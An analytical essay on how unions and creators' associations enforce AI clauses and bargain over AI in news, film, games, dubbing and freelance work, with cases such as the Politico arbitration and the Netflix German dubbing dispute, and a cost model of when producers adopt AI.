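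Arbitration awards are usually final. A union at a private company can ask a federal court to enforce one, and judges rarely reconsider the merits. When Portland State University did not comply with an award in 2025, the labour scholar Gordon Lafer said that in 30 years he had never heard of an employer doing that, according to OPB's *National and state labor leaders call on Portland State University to abide* (2025). The arbitrator in that case kept authority over it for only 90 days after the decision.

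The remedy also depends on the product. A company can switch off a website feature, but it cannot recall a film that millions of people have already watched, and an arbitrator has no power over a foreign distributor or streaming service that never signed the contract. An actor whose replica appears in a finished film without her consent is therefore likely to receive money for a use she might have refused.

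### The Politico case

The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that substantially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

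The dispute concerned two tools. The first, Live Summaries, produced running coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and of the vice-presidential debate that October. The union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook barred, and that the company removed errors without the usual correction notice (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). The second, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025 and wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. Its output included a false statement that *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law, and made-up lobbying causes for groups that do not exist.

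Workers interviewed in *AI in Court* (Reiber, 2025) said Politico first argued that the summaries were "just transcripts" and did not affect reporters, who don't transcribe. It also argued that the journalists' contract did not cover tools built by the technology and business side of the company. If the second argument had succeeded, an employer could have avoided almost any newsroom AI clause by moving the project to another department.

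The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to the union's summary, which stresses the points it won, he found that Politico had given neither notice nor a chance to bargain over either tool, and that both tools had published material without human editing. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision but that the company must "adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*).

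The two sides then negotiated the remedy for months. Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, which mentions no payment.

The human oversight rule probably did more than the notice rule to end the tools. If the contract had required only notice and bargaining, Politico could have given 60 days' notice, bargained and relaunched them. Under the oversight rule, editors would have had to check each report a subscriber requested, which would remove much of the reason to automate the reports.

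The grievance procedure was slow even though the breach was public. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, and the award came fifteen months later. That grievance must have concerned the summaries, since Report-Builder was not available to subscribers until March 2025. Politico used the summaries again at the October debate, after the grievance, and sold Report-Builder for at least eight months. Giving sixty days' notice would have delayed each tool by two months.

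The settlement lets Politico launch other AI tools if it follows the contract, and it does not protect against job losses from other causes. The union said it represented over 270 journalists in December 2025 and over 225 when it announced the shutdown in 2026. It did not explain the decrease or link it to AI.

Other arbitrators may find the award's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, and they will be reading different contracts. The union overstated the award's reach when it called it a precedent for the whole news industry.

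### The Fortnite charge

In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader character that talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who died in 2024, had agreed to let the company Respeecher use his archived recordings for such purposes, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. The voice therefore did not raise the usual problem of consent.

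SAG-AFTRA objected on behalf of other actors, who had previously imitated Vader's voice in games. On 19 May it filed a charge with the Labor Board against Llama Productions, which had signed the union's contract and is a subsidiary of Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Newsday reported that the charge accused the company of replacing union work "without providing notice to the union or the opportunity to bargain".

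SAG-AFTRA's members were on strike against the game companies at the time. While a new contract is being negotiated, an employer generally has to keep existing terms in place until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock. The union could therefore argue that Llama had broken the law by changing those terms on its own, without pointing to an AI clause that Llama had broken. The management-side law firm Proskauer pointed out that such disputes depend on the contract's wording, particularly the management-rights clause.

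The Board never publicly answered the question. NLRB's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings* lists the case as closed but gives no reason. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* reported that the union had withdrawn the charge by 31 July 2025, but it relied on posts on X that neither side had confirmed.

A withdrawal would fit the timing, because members had ratified a new video game agreement earlier that month and Llama was a party to it, according to ScreenHub's *SAG-AFTRA has ratified its 2025 Video Game Agreement*. NLRB's *Formosa Interactive, LLC and Formosa Ocean Post, LLC* records that a charge against Formosa Interactive, another party, was withdrawn on 16 July. Unions often drop charges when they reach a contract, because the new terms are worth more to them than a ruling.

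If that is what happened, the charge may have added a little pressure in the talks, but it did not stop the technology. Carcasole reported that in April 2026 Epic introduced a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* games add talking AI characters. Many of those creators have probably never signed a union contract.

### What little Hollywood's record shows

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often anyone has enforced the film and television AI clauses. Arbitration awards are private unless one of the parties releases them, and most grievances are settled before an award. The PEN Guild had good reason to publicise its victory, but when a union settles a replica dispute quietly, perhaps at the actor's request, there is no public record.

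A lack of well-known arbitration awards since 2023 could therefore mean that studios are complying, breaking the clauses undetected, settling disputes, or seldom doing anything the clauses restrict. Studio sources told TheWrap in 2026 that their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The stronger rules on synthetics took effect only that summer, so even a dispute that began immediately might not have reached an award by December.

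A lack of public reports about enforcement is poor evidence of whether the AI clauses work. Counts of notices, information requests and grievances would be better evidence, and the unions could publish them without naming any performer.

### Where enforcement breaks down

Vague tests for when an AI clause applies give an employer something to dispute at every stage. According to the union's chair, quoted in *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight* (Roush, 2025), the Politico contract applied to technology that would "materially and substantively impact bargaining unit job duties". The union won on that wording, but only after a hearing over whether machine summaries affected reporters' jobs at all.

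Unions at several McClatchy newspapers, including the *Miami Herald* and *The Kansas City Star*, rely on less specific contract language that requires advance notice of major technological changes. They filed grievances over a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). McClatchy can argue that the tool is not a major change. *The Sacramento Bee*'s newer contract has AI terms, and reporters there withhold their bylines from the tool's articles, but the paper still publishes the articles. At the *Idaho Statesman*, reporters fear that those who refuse to take part will fall behind in page views, which managers track.

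Some employers resist more precise terms. *The New York Times* and the investigative newsroom ProPublica both told CJR that the technology is changing too fast to set rules in a multi-year contract. That is a reasonable objection to naming particular tools, but a weaker one to requiring an editor to read whatever the newsroom publishes.

Work can also move to a company that the contract does not bind. In the Formosa case, SAG-AFTRA alleged that the company had shifted a game to a shell company to hire non-union performers. Sarah Elmaleh, who led the union's negotiators, told Michigan Public (2025) that some game companies advertised game roles under a commercials contract during the same strike. An actor who takes such a job may not learn which AI terms apply until after the recording. A union can reduce the problem by making the signatory responsible for its contractors, as the 2026 film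 contract does for companies that buy replicas.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is an unreliable substitute for a good AI clause in a contract. The Associated Press's union says the news agency ignored its request to bargain over AI, according to Poynter. A charge over such a refusal could take years to reach a decision. In *X Factor S2 LLC* (2026), the NLRB ruled in August 2026 on a film crew union's charge that, judging by its case number, appears to have been filed in mid-2023. For most of 2025 the Board could not decide cases because President Trump had dismissed a member, leaving too few to vote.

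The Board may also send the dispute back to arbitration if a contract covers it. It did so in the NLRB case *STX Productions, LLC and Muchas Bromas, LLC*, in which the charging party filed a charge in March 2021 and withdrew it a year later.

Even a union that wins may not recover what the employer saved. Suppose a publisher's AI tool saves it $10,000 a month, and the contract requires 60 days' notice. Giving notice would cost the publisher about $20,000 in delayed savings. If it launches without notice and the union takes fifteen months to win, as at Politico, the publisher has saved $150,000. If the award only orders it to give notice and bargain, the publisher keeps that money, although it also has to pay its lawyers and may lose the tool.

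Undetected breaches make the problem worse. A studio that secretly gives a synthetic performer a part worth $2,600 saves that sum each time. If the union discovers one such part in five and wins every case, damages must average more than $13,000 for the studio to lose money. If the union wins only half its cases, the average must exceed $26,000. The 2026 film contract allows damages above the actor's lost pay but leaves the amount to the arbitrator.

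A union can deal with much of this when it negotiates the clause. The clause can require the employer to keep records of AI use and let the union inspect them, or bar a launch until an arbitrator has ruled. It can also set damages in advance. At $500 for each day of use without notice, the publisher in the example would owe about $228,000 after fifteen months, more than the tool had saved.

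## Bargaining for a whole sector, and for freelancers

Even a clause with strict record-keeping and fixed damages binds only the employers that signed the contract. Sectoral bargaining is meant to remove that limit by setting terms for a whole industry or occupation.

### How far an agreement reaches

In firm-level bargaining, a union negotiates with one employer, as the Blizzard workers' union did. In multi-employer bargaining, several employers negotiate together, and the contract binds those that choose to take part. In pattern bargaining, a union settles with one employer and then presses that employer's rivals to accept the same terms, as American car workers did for decades. Sectoral bargaining covers the most employers when its terms also bind those that took no part in the talks.

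Hollywood combines several of these. The major studios bargain together through the AMPTP, while many smaller producers sign union contracts one by one because they want to hire union members. The guilds also copy each other's gains, as with the notice clause on AI training. In 2026 the directors' guild renewed its 2023 rule that a person must do its members' work and gained control for directors over AI-generated footage (DGA, 2026). These contracts cover most expensive American film and television, so they work much like a sectoral agreement, but no public authority can impose them on a producer that hires no union members.

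### Why common terms help, and when they fail

Suppose two companies dub foreign series into German, and each series costs €50,000 with human actors or €10,000 with synthetic voices. If only one company promises to hire humans, it must charge €40,000 more than its rival or absorb the difference, and its actors may lose their work because of the promise meant to protect them. If both companies make the promise, neither can undercut the other by dropping its actors, so a company that would rather hire people can afford to.

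The streaming service that buys the dubbed version still pays the higher price, so it may order fewer German versions or buy them abroad. Commenting on a German bill to make streaming services invest in local production, the film crews' union ver.di (2026) said film production moves extremely easily between countries. It blamed other countries' subsidies and tax incentives for much of the lost investment, and said Germany's roughly 30,000 film workers had had two years of patchy employment. AI terms probably affect where a crew films less than subsidies do. They could matter more in dubbing, because a company can generate a German synthetic voice anywhere. A rule that applied wherever viewers watch the film would be harder to avoid than one that applied only where a company records it.

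A studio that uses only AI is even harder to reach. It employs no actors who could strike and has little reason to join an employers' association. Even if a government extended a film agreement to every producer, its terms on actors' pay and consent would cover nobody there. A fee on each synthetic role would apply to such a studio, but Hollywood's film actors failed to win one in 2026.

Uniform terms can also favour large firms. A studio with its own labour lawyers can manage a month of talks over a synthetic role more easily than a producer with five employees. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company made a similar complaint, alleging that the miners' union and the big mining companies had agreed on wages that small mines could not pay. The US Supreme Court held that a union loses its protection from antitrust law if it agrees with one group of employers to impose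 terms on others. A union may still seek the same AI terms from every employer, but it must decide to do so on its own and cannot promise the big studios that it will.

### Extension in Germany and France

In Germany, sector-wide terms start as an agreement between a union and an employers' association. By law the agreement binds only their members, although many employers write the same terms into everyone's contract. To reach the remaining firms, the union and the association must jointly ask the federal labour ministry to extend the agreement. The ministry publishes the request so that affected firms can comment. A committee of three union and three employer representatives must then approve the extension, and the ministry must find that it serves the public interest. Once extended, the terms bind every employer in the sector the agreement describes. The employer representatives can block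 a request, and the ministry grants few.

German film workers have asked for collective agreements to be extended to their whole sector, a demand listed in a call to action by ver.di and the actors' union BFFS (2023). They did not get this for AI. The resulting AI agreement binds only companies and actors already tied to the collective agreement, according to *Der KI-Tarifvertrag für die Film- und Fernsehbranche* by the producers' association Produktionsallianz (2025).

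Producers outside the agreement can copy its AI annex into their actors' contracts. But the law firm SKW Schwarz warns in *AI-related provisions in Cast- and Crew Agreements* (2026) that German courts have not settled whether producers may do this without adopting the rest of the agreement. Broadcasters and streaming services also impose AI rules on the producers they hire. Some forbid AI or require consent for each use, and many demand a full record of the prompts. These rules apply to any producer that wants the commission, unionised or not. But the records go to the broadcaster, not the union, and the broadcaster can drop the rules whenever it likes.

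French ministers extend agreements more readily. For employees, representative unions and employers' organisations sign a sector agreement, the labour ministry publishes a notice and consults a national commission, and the minister then issues an order making the agreement binding on every employer in the sector. Screenwriters are usually authors rather than employees, but France can also extend agreements between authors' and producers' organisations. Screenwriters and film producers signed one on 15 October 2025, and an order dated the next day extended it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On AI, however, the parties promised only "constructive and regular dialogue" about its use in writing and developing scripts, so the extension applied only that promise to the rest of the sector.

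### What German film actors won

The German talks began in late 2023 and took more than a year. In January 2024 the producers were asking for lower fees and resisting a promise not to use AI in ways that cut shooting days, according to ver.di's *In der vierten Tarifrunde fordern die Produzenten Gagenabsenkung* (2024). When the two sides reached an AI agreement in February 2025, Produktionsallianz's deputy managing director said the producers had averted "ein KI-Moratorium", a pause on AI. The agreement instead regulates four uses of generative AI. Wolters Kluwer's *From Hollywood to Germany* compares it with the American actors' 2023 contract.

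| Use of AI | Example | German rule |
|---|---|---|
| Digital modification | Making an actor look 20 years younger | Written consent, except for changes faithful to the script, ordinary post-production and dubbing |
| Digital replica | Putting an actor in a scene she never filmed | Consent, and usually pay |
| Partial digital embodiment | Putting an actor's face on a stunt double | Consent, and usually pay |
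| Artificial performer | Blending recordings of several actors into a new person | Consent only if people who know an actor would recognise her |

A producer that uses a replica pays for "fictitious shooting days", the days the actor would have needed to film the scenes herself. The agreement estimates these mainly from the length of the whole scene, but producers want to count only the time the replica is visible or audible. If a replica appears for 20 seconds of a three-minute scene, the agreement's method counts nine times as much material as the producers' method. The producer owes no separate fee if the replica does not significantly extend the work the actor already agreed to do, or if it appears in a scene she is in anyway.

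Some German terms are weaker than their American equivalents. A German actor can give consent in her general contract, whereas the American contract requires a separately signed statement. She also cannot refuse in bad faith to let a replica be used for a dangerous scene. The German agreement acknowledges that artificial performers may affect jobs, but it does not require producers to give notice or bargain before using one, as Wolters Kluwer points out. German actors depend less on their contract, though, because German law already gives them rights over their performances and likenesses.

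None of this compensates the crew. An actor can collect a fee for two shooting days that never took place, but the make-up artists and camera operators who would have worked on them get nothing. In *Mit uns*, Heinrich Schafmeister wrote for the BFFS that collective agreements are poorly suited to AI uses unconnected with an actor's employment. An AI company that trains on old films, for instance, employs none of the actors in them.

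The AI terms were due to expire on 30 June 2026. SKW Schwarz still treated them as part of the film agreement in July, which suggests they were still in force. When a German agreement expires, its terms generally continue for people already employed under it until a new arrangement replaces them. But film actors are hired anew for each production, so an actor who signed after the expiry date could not rely on those terms.

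### Netflix and the German dubbing actors

Germany also has a form of collective bargaining for self-employed creators and performers. Under section 36 of the Copyright Act, their associations can agree joint remuneration rules with a user of their work, or with an association of users, and courts treat pay set under these rules as fair. The German parliament's research service listed such rules for film directors, screenwriters and camera operators (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2016). Many of the rules bind only one company. Disney has agreed rules with the BFFS on further payments to dubbing actors from a film's earnings (BFFS, 2025), and Netflix has others for dubbing and film actors.

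Netflix and the union added AI terms for dubbing in 2025. BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025) requires an actor's separate, explicit consent before anyone uses a replica of her voice for a role she was not hired to play. It also requires her consent for a synthetic voice made from her recordings, even if it does not sound like any particular person. American publicity law would give no such right to an audiobook narrator whose recordings went into a blended voice. But the Netflix rule sets no fee for either use, and it does not let an actor object to a synthetic voice made entirely from other people's recordings.

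Another clause, which has caused most of the trouble, has the actor consent, as far as consent is necessary, to the use of her recordings so that Netflix can work with powerful AI systems, "optimise" them and improve their quality. The clause does not mention training, but improving an AI system with recordings sounds much like training it. The VDS, an association of German voice actors, objected to similar language in the contract Netflix requires individual actors to sign, and its members began refusing to sign (Reuters, *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns*, 2026). Netflix told Reuters that people had misunderstood the clause (Schock, *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt*, 2026).

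The dispute set two groups of actors against each other. The BFFS has more than 4,300 members and the VDS fewer than 700, according to heise's *Netflix Dubbing*. A law firm hired by the VDS concluded that the clause was invalid because it was not transparent. Artur-Axel Wandtke, a copyright scholar commissioned by the BFFS, rejected that opinion and found that the AI rule improved actors' legal position. He sits on the union's advisory board, although the BFFS told heise that the board took no part in the Netflix talks. Neither opinion comes from a disinterested source, and no court has ruled on the clause.

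Netflix recast actors who refused to sign. According to *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters 2026), it replaced the German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat*, and some of its own productions came out with no German soundtrack. In November 2026 Netflix and the BFFS agreed to raise the yearly pot for successful titles from €475,000 to €750,000, starting in January 2027, according to Schock, who cites the trade magazine DWDL. The most successful series would earn about €71,000, or €1,420 per actor if 50 actors shared it equally. The new deal does not change the position on AI training, and actors who refuse Netflix's contract on principle get none of the money.

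The VDS instead asked Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, to examine whether Netflix is abusing its market power, according to *Netflix unter Druck* (Hesse, 2026). One VDS member, Matti Klemm, requested his personal data to find out what Netflix had done with his voice. He says the response shows that Netflix trained AI on his recordings without asking or paying him, and he plans to sue by the end of 2026, according to BÖRSE ONLINE. Netflix says its use of AI is lawful and points to its agreement with the BFFS. A union agreement can therefore weaken the position of workers who object to it, which is a risk of sectoral bargaining whenever workers disagree.

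In May 2026 the BFFS proposed another way to reach companies that stay outside its agreements. It wants the law on streaming services' investment in German production to include the standards of the sector agreements. This could work much like an extension, but the employers' representatives would not need to approve it.

### France, Italy and Britain

French law presumes that performers are employees, so dubbing actors there can bargain collectively without the difficulties that freelancers face. They have still asked the state for help with AI. In a parliamentary question, *Protection des comédiens de doublage face à l'intelligence artificielle*, Lingemann asked the culture minister to modernise the rules for dubbing and said that a petition by the campaign #TouchePasMaVF ("hands off my French version") had drawn more than 150,000 signatures.

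Italian dubbing actors struck in early 2023, and their renewed national contract limits the use of their voices for AI. Italy has no working procedure for extending a collective agreement to employers not bound by it. Judges often use the pay in national contracts to decide whether such an employer's wages are fair, but that does not give them a reason to impose an AI clause.

In Britain, the performers' union Equity negotiates with Pact, which represents independent film and television producers. In a December 2025 ballot, about 99 percent of the Equity members who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set. The ballot only tested opinion and did not authorise industrial action. After the American actors' 2026 deal, Equity said that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries*. This is pattern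 bargaining across a border, which is practical because many of the same studios film in both countries. A deal with Pact would still bind only producers that adopt its terms, because Britain has had no general procedure for extending such deals to other employers since 1980.

### Why American freelancers risk breaking the law

American antitrust law treats each freelance illustrator as a separate business. If ten of them agree not to draw a book cover for less than $800, they have probably fixed prices, which is illegal however low the old fees were. A publisher could sue them for three times its loss, and the law also allows criminal charges. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for sympathetic cases. It held that self-employed lawyers in Washington had taken part in an illegal boycott when they stopped taking new cases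 for poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

Unions escape these rules through an exemption for labour disputes, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers any freelancers. In 1968 the Supreme Court let the musicians' union set terms for self-employed bandleaders because they competed with its members for work. In 2022 a federal appeals court went further, holding that Puerto Rican jockeys could refuse to race in a pay dispute even though they were independent contractors, because they were seeking pay for their labour. An illustrator who negotiates a fee for drawing a cover resembles the jockeys, but one who licenses finished pictures looks more like the fishermen whom the Supreme Court refused to exempt in 1942 because they were selling fish. The jockeys' ruling binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states, so it offers little security to an illustrator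 in New York or California.

Freelancers can safely work together to lobby for new laws or support a lawsuit, and each can decide alone to refuse jobs that involve correcting AI output. An association can publish a model contract that forbids AI training, as long as its members remain free to sign something else. An agreement to boycott every publisher that rejects the model contract would be much riskier.

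### The European rules for the self-employed

European Union competition law posed a similar problem. In 2014 the EU's highest court considered a Dutch agreement that set minimum fees for self-employed musicians who stood in for orchestra members. It held that competition law did not apply if the musicians were really in the same position as employees, but could apply if they were truly independent.

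The European Commission extended this protection in September 2022 guidelines covering people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. Competition law does not apply to their collective agreements on working conditions if they earn at least half of their work income from one client, work side by side with the client's employees, or work through a digital labour platform. An illustrator who earns €18,000 of her €30,000 income from one publisher meets the income test, but one who earns €3,000 from each of ten publishers does not.

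The illustrator with ten clients may still be able to bargain. The Commission said it would not act against agreements between self-employed people and a client with at least ten staff or a yearly turnover above €2 million, which covers most publishers worth bargaining with. It will also generally leave alone agreements that authors and performers make under national laws based on the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

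The guidelines do not oblige clients to negotiate, however, and they do not bind national courts. They also do not cover freelancers who employ assistants or agreements on the prices that consumers pay. Europe has removed much of the legal risk of bargaining collectively, but freelancers still need leverage, and a publisher that can generate its covers with AI may not care if its illustrators refuse to work.

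### Bills and boards in the United States

The Protecting Working Musicians Act, a bill first introduced in 2021 that Congress has not passed, would let independent musicians bargain together over licences without breaking antitrust law. The first version covered bargaining with large streaming platforms, and a 2023 version added companies that develop generative AI. The bill would help a songwriter negotiate a price for the use of her songs in AI training, but it would not help her keep a jingle commission, because an advertiser that buys a song from an AI company needs no licence from her.

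States may be able to let freelancers bargain collectively, because federal antitrust law generally does not apply to a policy that a state clearly adopts and actively supervises. Massachusetts voters used this principle in 2024 to let ride-hailing drivers bargain across their whole industry, although companies treat them as independent contractors. California passed its own law for drivers in 2025. A state could write a similar law for freelance illustrators or narrators, but it would be harder to run, because a few apps control most ride-hailing, while thousands of clients, many in other states, buy illustrations.

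A wage board sets minimum terms by public decision, so it doesn't need employers to agree. California's Fast Food Council has four members representing the restaurants, four representing the workers and a neutral chair. A state law set a $20 minimum hourly wage for large fast food chains from April 2024, and the council can raise it by up to 3.5 percent a year. A wage board for creative work could set a minimum fee for an audiobook hour or for correcting a page of machine translation.

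Higher minimum pay would help people whose clients still need them, but it might speed up displacement for others. If a synthetic narrator costs $200 and a human costs $2,500, a publisher saves $2,300 by switching. Raising the minimum for human narrators to $3,000 increases the saving to $2,800. To slow the switch, a board would need power over the use of AI as well as over pay, such as the power to require a fee for each synthetic narration. A legislature would have to grant that power expressly, and AI companies would probably challenge it in court.

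### Collective licences for AI training

An older way for copyright owners to act together is to authorise a collecting society to license their work and divide the income. The US Supreme Court held in 1979 that a society's blanket licence is not automatically price-fixing, partly because it saves buyers from negotiating with thousands of songwriters. A freelancer who could not lawfully join a fee boycott can therefore often join a collective licence.

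The Swedish music society STIM launched a licence for AI companies in September 2025. Companies pay licence fees and a share of their revenue, and songwriters receive an upfront payment when a company trains on their music. GEMA, the German society that won the lyrics case against OpenAI, had published its price a year earlier. GEMA wants 30 percent of an AI music service's net income, with a guaranteed minimum, and a further share when people use the generated songs elsewhere. A service with €10 million in net income would owe €3 million. An equal split among GEMA's roughly 100,000 members would give each €30 before costs, but GEMA would divide the money according to whose music the company used or how often people play it.

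Licences for text are at an earlier stage. The German society VG Wort lets companies use its members' texts in their internal AI systems as part of a wider office licence. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency has added some workplace uses of AI to its business licences. In 2025 it announced a separate training licence with authors' and publishers' societies. A staff writer or translator whose employer owns the copyright would usually get nothing from these licences.

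Some countries can extend a collective licence to non-members, much as others extend a collective agreement. In Sweden and its Nordic neighbours, a licence from a representative society can also cover copyright owners who never joined, unless they opt out. An AI company then doesn't have to search for every illustrator, and people who would otherwise be too hard to find get paid. But the licence also gives permission on behalf of people who may not want to give it. Spain's culture ministry proposed extended licences for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew the plan within weeks, after many artists protested that it would take away their right to refuse.

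For an illustrator who has lost her commissions, a licence only partly substitutes for a bargaining agreement, because it pays her for AI training and not for the lost work. A collecting society could in principle limit a service's output as well as set a price, as British record companies once limited the hours of records the BBC could play. None of the published AI licences limits how many songs or pictures a service may produce.

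## Testing whether these tools slow AI deployment

A licence that sets a price but doesn't limit output may not slow an AI music service's growth. Lawsuits and union contracts might slow deployment more. Tech Policy Press' *How major labor unions are positioning on AI* predicted in 2025 that unions would be critical to the pace and reach of AI adoption, and technology companies warn that copyright suits could hold back the whole field. There is little evidence for either claim. Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption*, which describes a research project on German workplaces, calls workers' say over new technology a possible lever that "remains largely unstudied".

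### What would count as slowing

The clearest sign of slowing would be a company releasing an AI system, or a producer starting to use one, months later than it otherwise would have. A contract might also limit AI without delaying any release, in which case AI would spread less in the work the contract covers than in comparable work it does not cover. Or a company might release on time but change the product, as Udio did when it stopped customers from downloading songs. Such a change redirects AI more than it slows it, but it may matter more than a delay to a composer who writes jingles.

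A test needs a comparison group because AI use has risen almost everywhere since 2023. Suppose producers used AI on 10 percent of both union and non-union productions in 2023, and three years later on 40 percent of the union ones and 60 percent of the others. AI use on union productions would have quadrupled, but the contract might still have kept it 20 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. If the union productions had bigger budgets, that difference might explain part of the gap. And if producers responded to the contract by filming abroad, AI use in union work could fall while total use stayed the same.

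### A rule for when a producer uses AI

A producer that looks only at money will use AI for a job when

saving > per-use payments + delay cost + expected liability.

The saving is the price of the human's work minus the price of the AI tool, adjusted for any difference in quality. Per-use payments are fees the producer owes for each use, such as a replica fee to an actor. Delay cost is what the producer loses while it waits for consent or for a notice period to end. Expected liability is the chance of having to pay damages multiplied by the likely amount, so a 5 percent chance of a $30,000 judgment counts as $1,500. The rule excludes money the producer owes whatever it decides.

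In this example, a publisher can pay a narrator who could start at once $2,500 for an audiobook, or use a synthetic voice for $200 and save $2,300. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| What the publisher faces | Cost of choosing AI for this book | Saving left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal or contract cost | $0 | $2,300 | AI |
| $1 million settlement for past copying | $0 | $2,300 | AI |
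| $1,000 fee for each synthetic narration | $1,000 | $1,300 | AI |
| $2,500 fee for each synthetic narration | $2,500 | –$200 | Narrator |
| A month's delay to an old title | $100 | $2,200 | AI |
| A month's delay to a book timed for a film's release | $3,000 | –$700 | Narrator |
| 5 percent chance of a $30,000 judgment | $1,500 | $800 | AI |
| $1,000 fee, $500 delay cost and 3 percent chance of a $30,000 judgment | $2,400 | –$100 | Narrator |

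The settlement doesn't change the publisher's decision because the publisher owes the $1 million whichever voice it uses. It could change the decision if it left the publisher short of cash or convinced it that the next book would bring another suit. The last row shows that several modest costs can together change the decision when none would alone.

A delay deters far more when it applies to every job than when it applies once. Suppose the publisher produces 300 audiobooks a year and its contract requires a month's notice before it introduces the synthetic voice. It loses the saving on about 25 books, or $57,500, and then saves $2,300 on every book after that. Politico's notice clause also applies once per tool. The film actors' contract requires notice for each synthetic role, so the delay recurs with every role.

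The rule also explains why charging the AI company has little effect on its customers. If the maker of the synthetic voice had to give copyright owners 30 percent of its income and passed on the whole cost, the price would rise from $200 to about $286, and the publisher would still save more than $2,200. Based on Stevens's estimate, doubling the price of AI would have cost the most exposed firms only about three cents for every dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces. Some AI companies, including Microsoft and Adobe, also promise to cover certain business customers' copyright claims, which removes most of the liability those customers would otherwise expect.

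SAG-AFTRA's bargaining position in 2026 fits the rule closely. According to Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, its chief negotiator wanted penalties that would wipe out the saving from synthetic performers. The studios refused these penalties, which would have left them with no financial reason to use synthetic performers.

Producers also respond to awards rules and public opinion, which no contract or lawsuit controls. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences now limits its acting awards to performances that humans demonstrably gave, as Hannan notes, which makes a synthetic lead less valuable to a film competing for Oscars. Almost three in five Americans think it would be unacceptable for a studio to release a film with a script written entirely by AI, according to a study reported by TheWrap. If studios cast few synthetic stars, the union's contract will be only one of several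 possible reasons.

### AI use in film, games, advertising and music

Studios have expanded their use of AI quickly under the contracts that ended the 2023 strikes. In mid-2025 Netflix announced the first generative AI footage in the final cut of one of its original productions, according to Dafinchi's results summary, *NFLX (2025 - Q2)*. A year later Netflix said that its creative partners had used generative AI on about 300 titles so far in 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, quotes Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos as saying that the AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* took half the time and half the money. Netflix also bought the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company in March, reportedly for up to $600 million. It probably would not have paid that much if it expected union contracts to keep the tools out of its productions.

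The count of 300 titles is weak evidence of how well the contracts work, because Netflix did not publish its total number of titles or the amount of AI in each. A title with one retouched crowd scene may count the same as one with 17 minutes of battle footage. Most of the use was in post-production, as *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) also reports. The AI terms in actors' and writers' contracts cover little of that work. The contract of the film crews' union, IATSE, treats its members' use of AI as union work, according to Hannan, so it affects who operates the tool more than whether the studio uses it.

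Netflix named three examples, according to Far Out's *Netflix have used generative AI on 300 titles in 2026*: *The American Experiment*, an Indian thriller and a Brazilian series. American union contracts would not normally cover the last two. Because Netflix chose the examples, they are not evidence about the other 297 titles. Netflix could resolve much of the question by publishing the share of union and non-union productions that used AI, with separate figures for post-production and for acting or writing.

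Some of the AI work may not have replaced anyone. Netflix told shareholders that some productions would have had to leave out important shots without AI. In the adoption rule, the gain from those shots is a better film rather than a cheaper crew, so a fee based on displaced workers' wages would be zero.

Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) describes an industry that moved from resisting AI to experimenting with it, and then to choosing particular uses for it. It reports that the streaming service Peacock introduced an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen to help viewers find programmes.

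The figures for games are weaker evidence. In the Game Developers Conference's yearly surveys, 49 percent of respondents in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025 worked at companies that used generative AI. The performers' strike began between the two surveys, but it concerned voices and recorded movement, while developers also use AI for code, concept art and marketing. Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, has required developers since 2024 to disclose AI-generated content. Researchers might get a better test by comparing the disclosures for games that used performers under SAG-AFTRA's agreement with those for similar games that did not.

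AI can spread quickly where these tools have little effect, as it has in American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements in its first count in May 2026. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. After the November elections, Nieman Lab reported a count of $187 million, which may not use the same method.

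A campaign owes no synthetic performer fee if its advertisement maker has not signed SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract. Campaigns also often want to answer an opponent the same day, and hiring people can cause delay. More than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. But political advertising always surges before an election, and there is no published count of AI use among advertisers who did sign the contract. The growth in AI campaign ads therefore can't show on its own whether the fee slows AI use.

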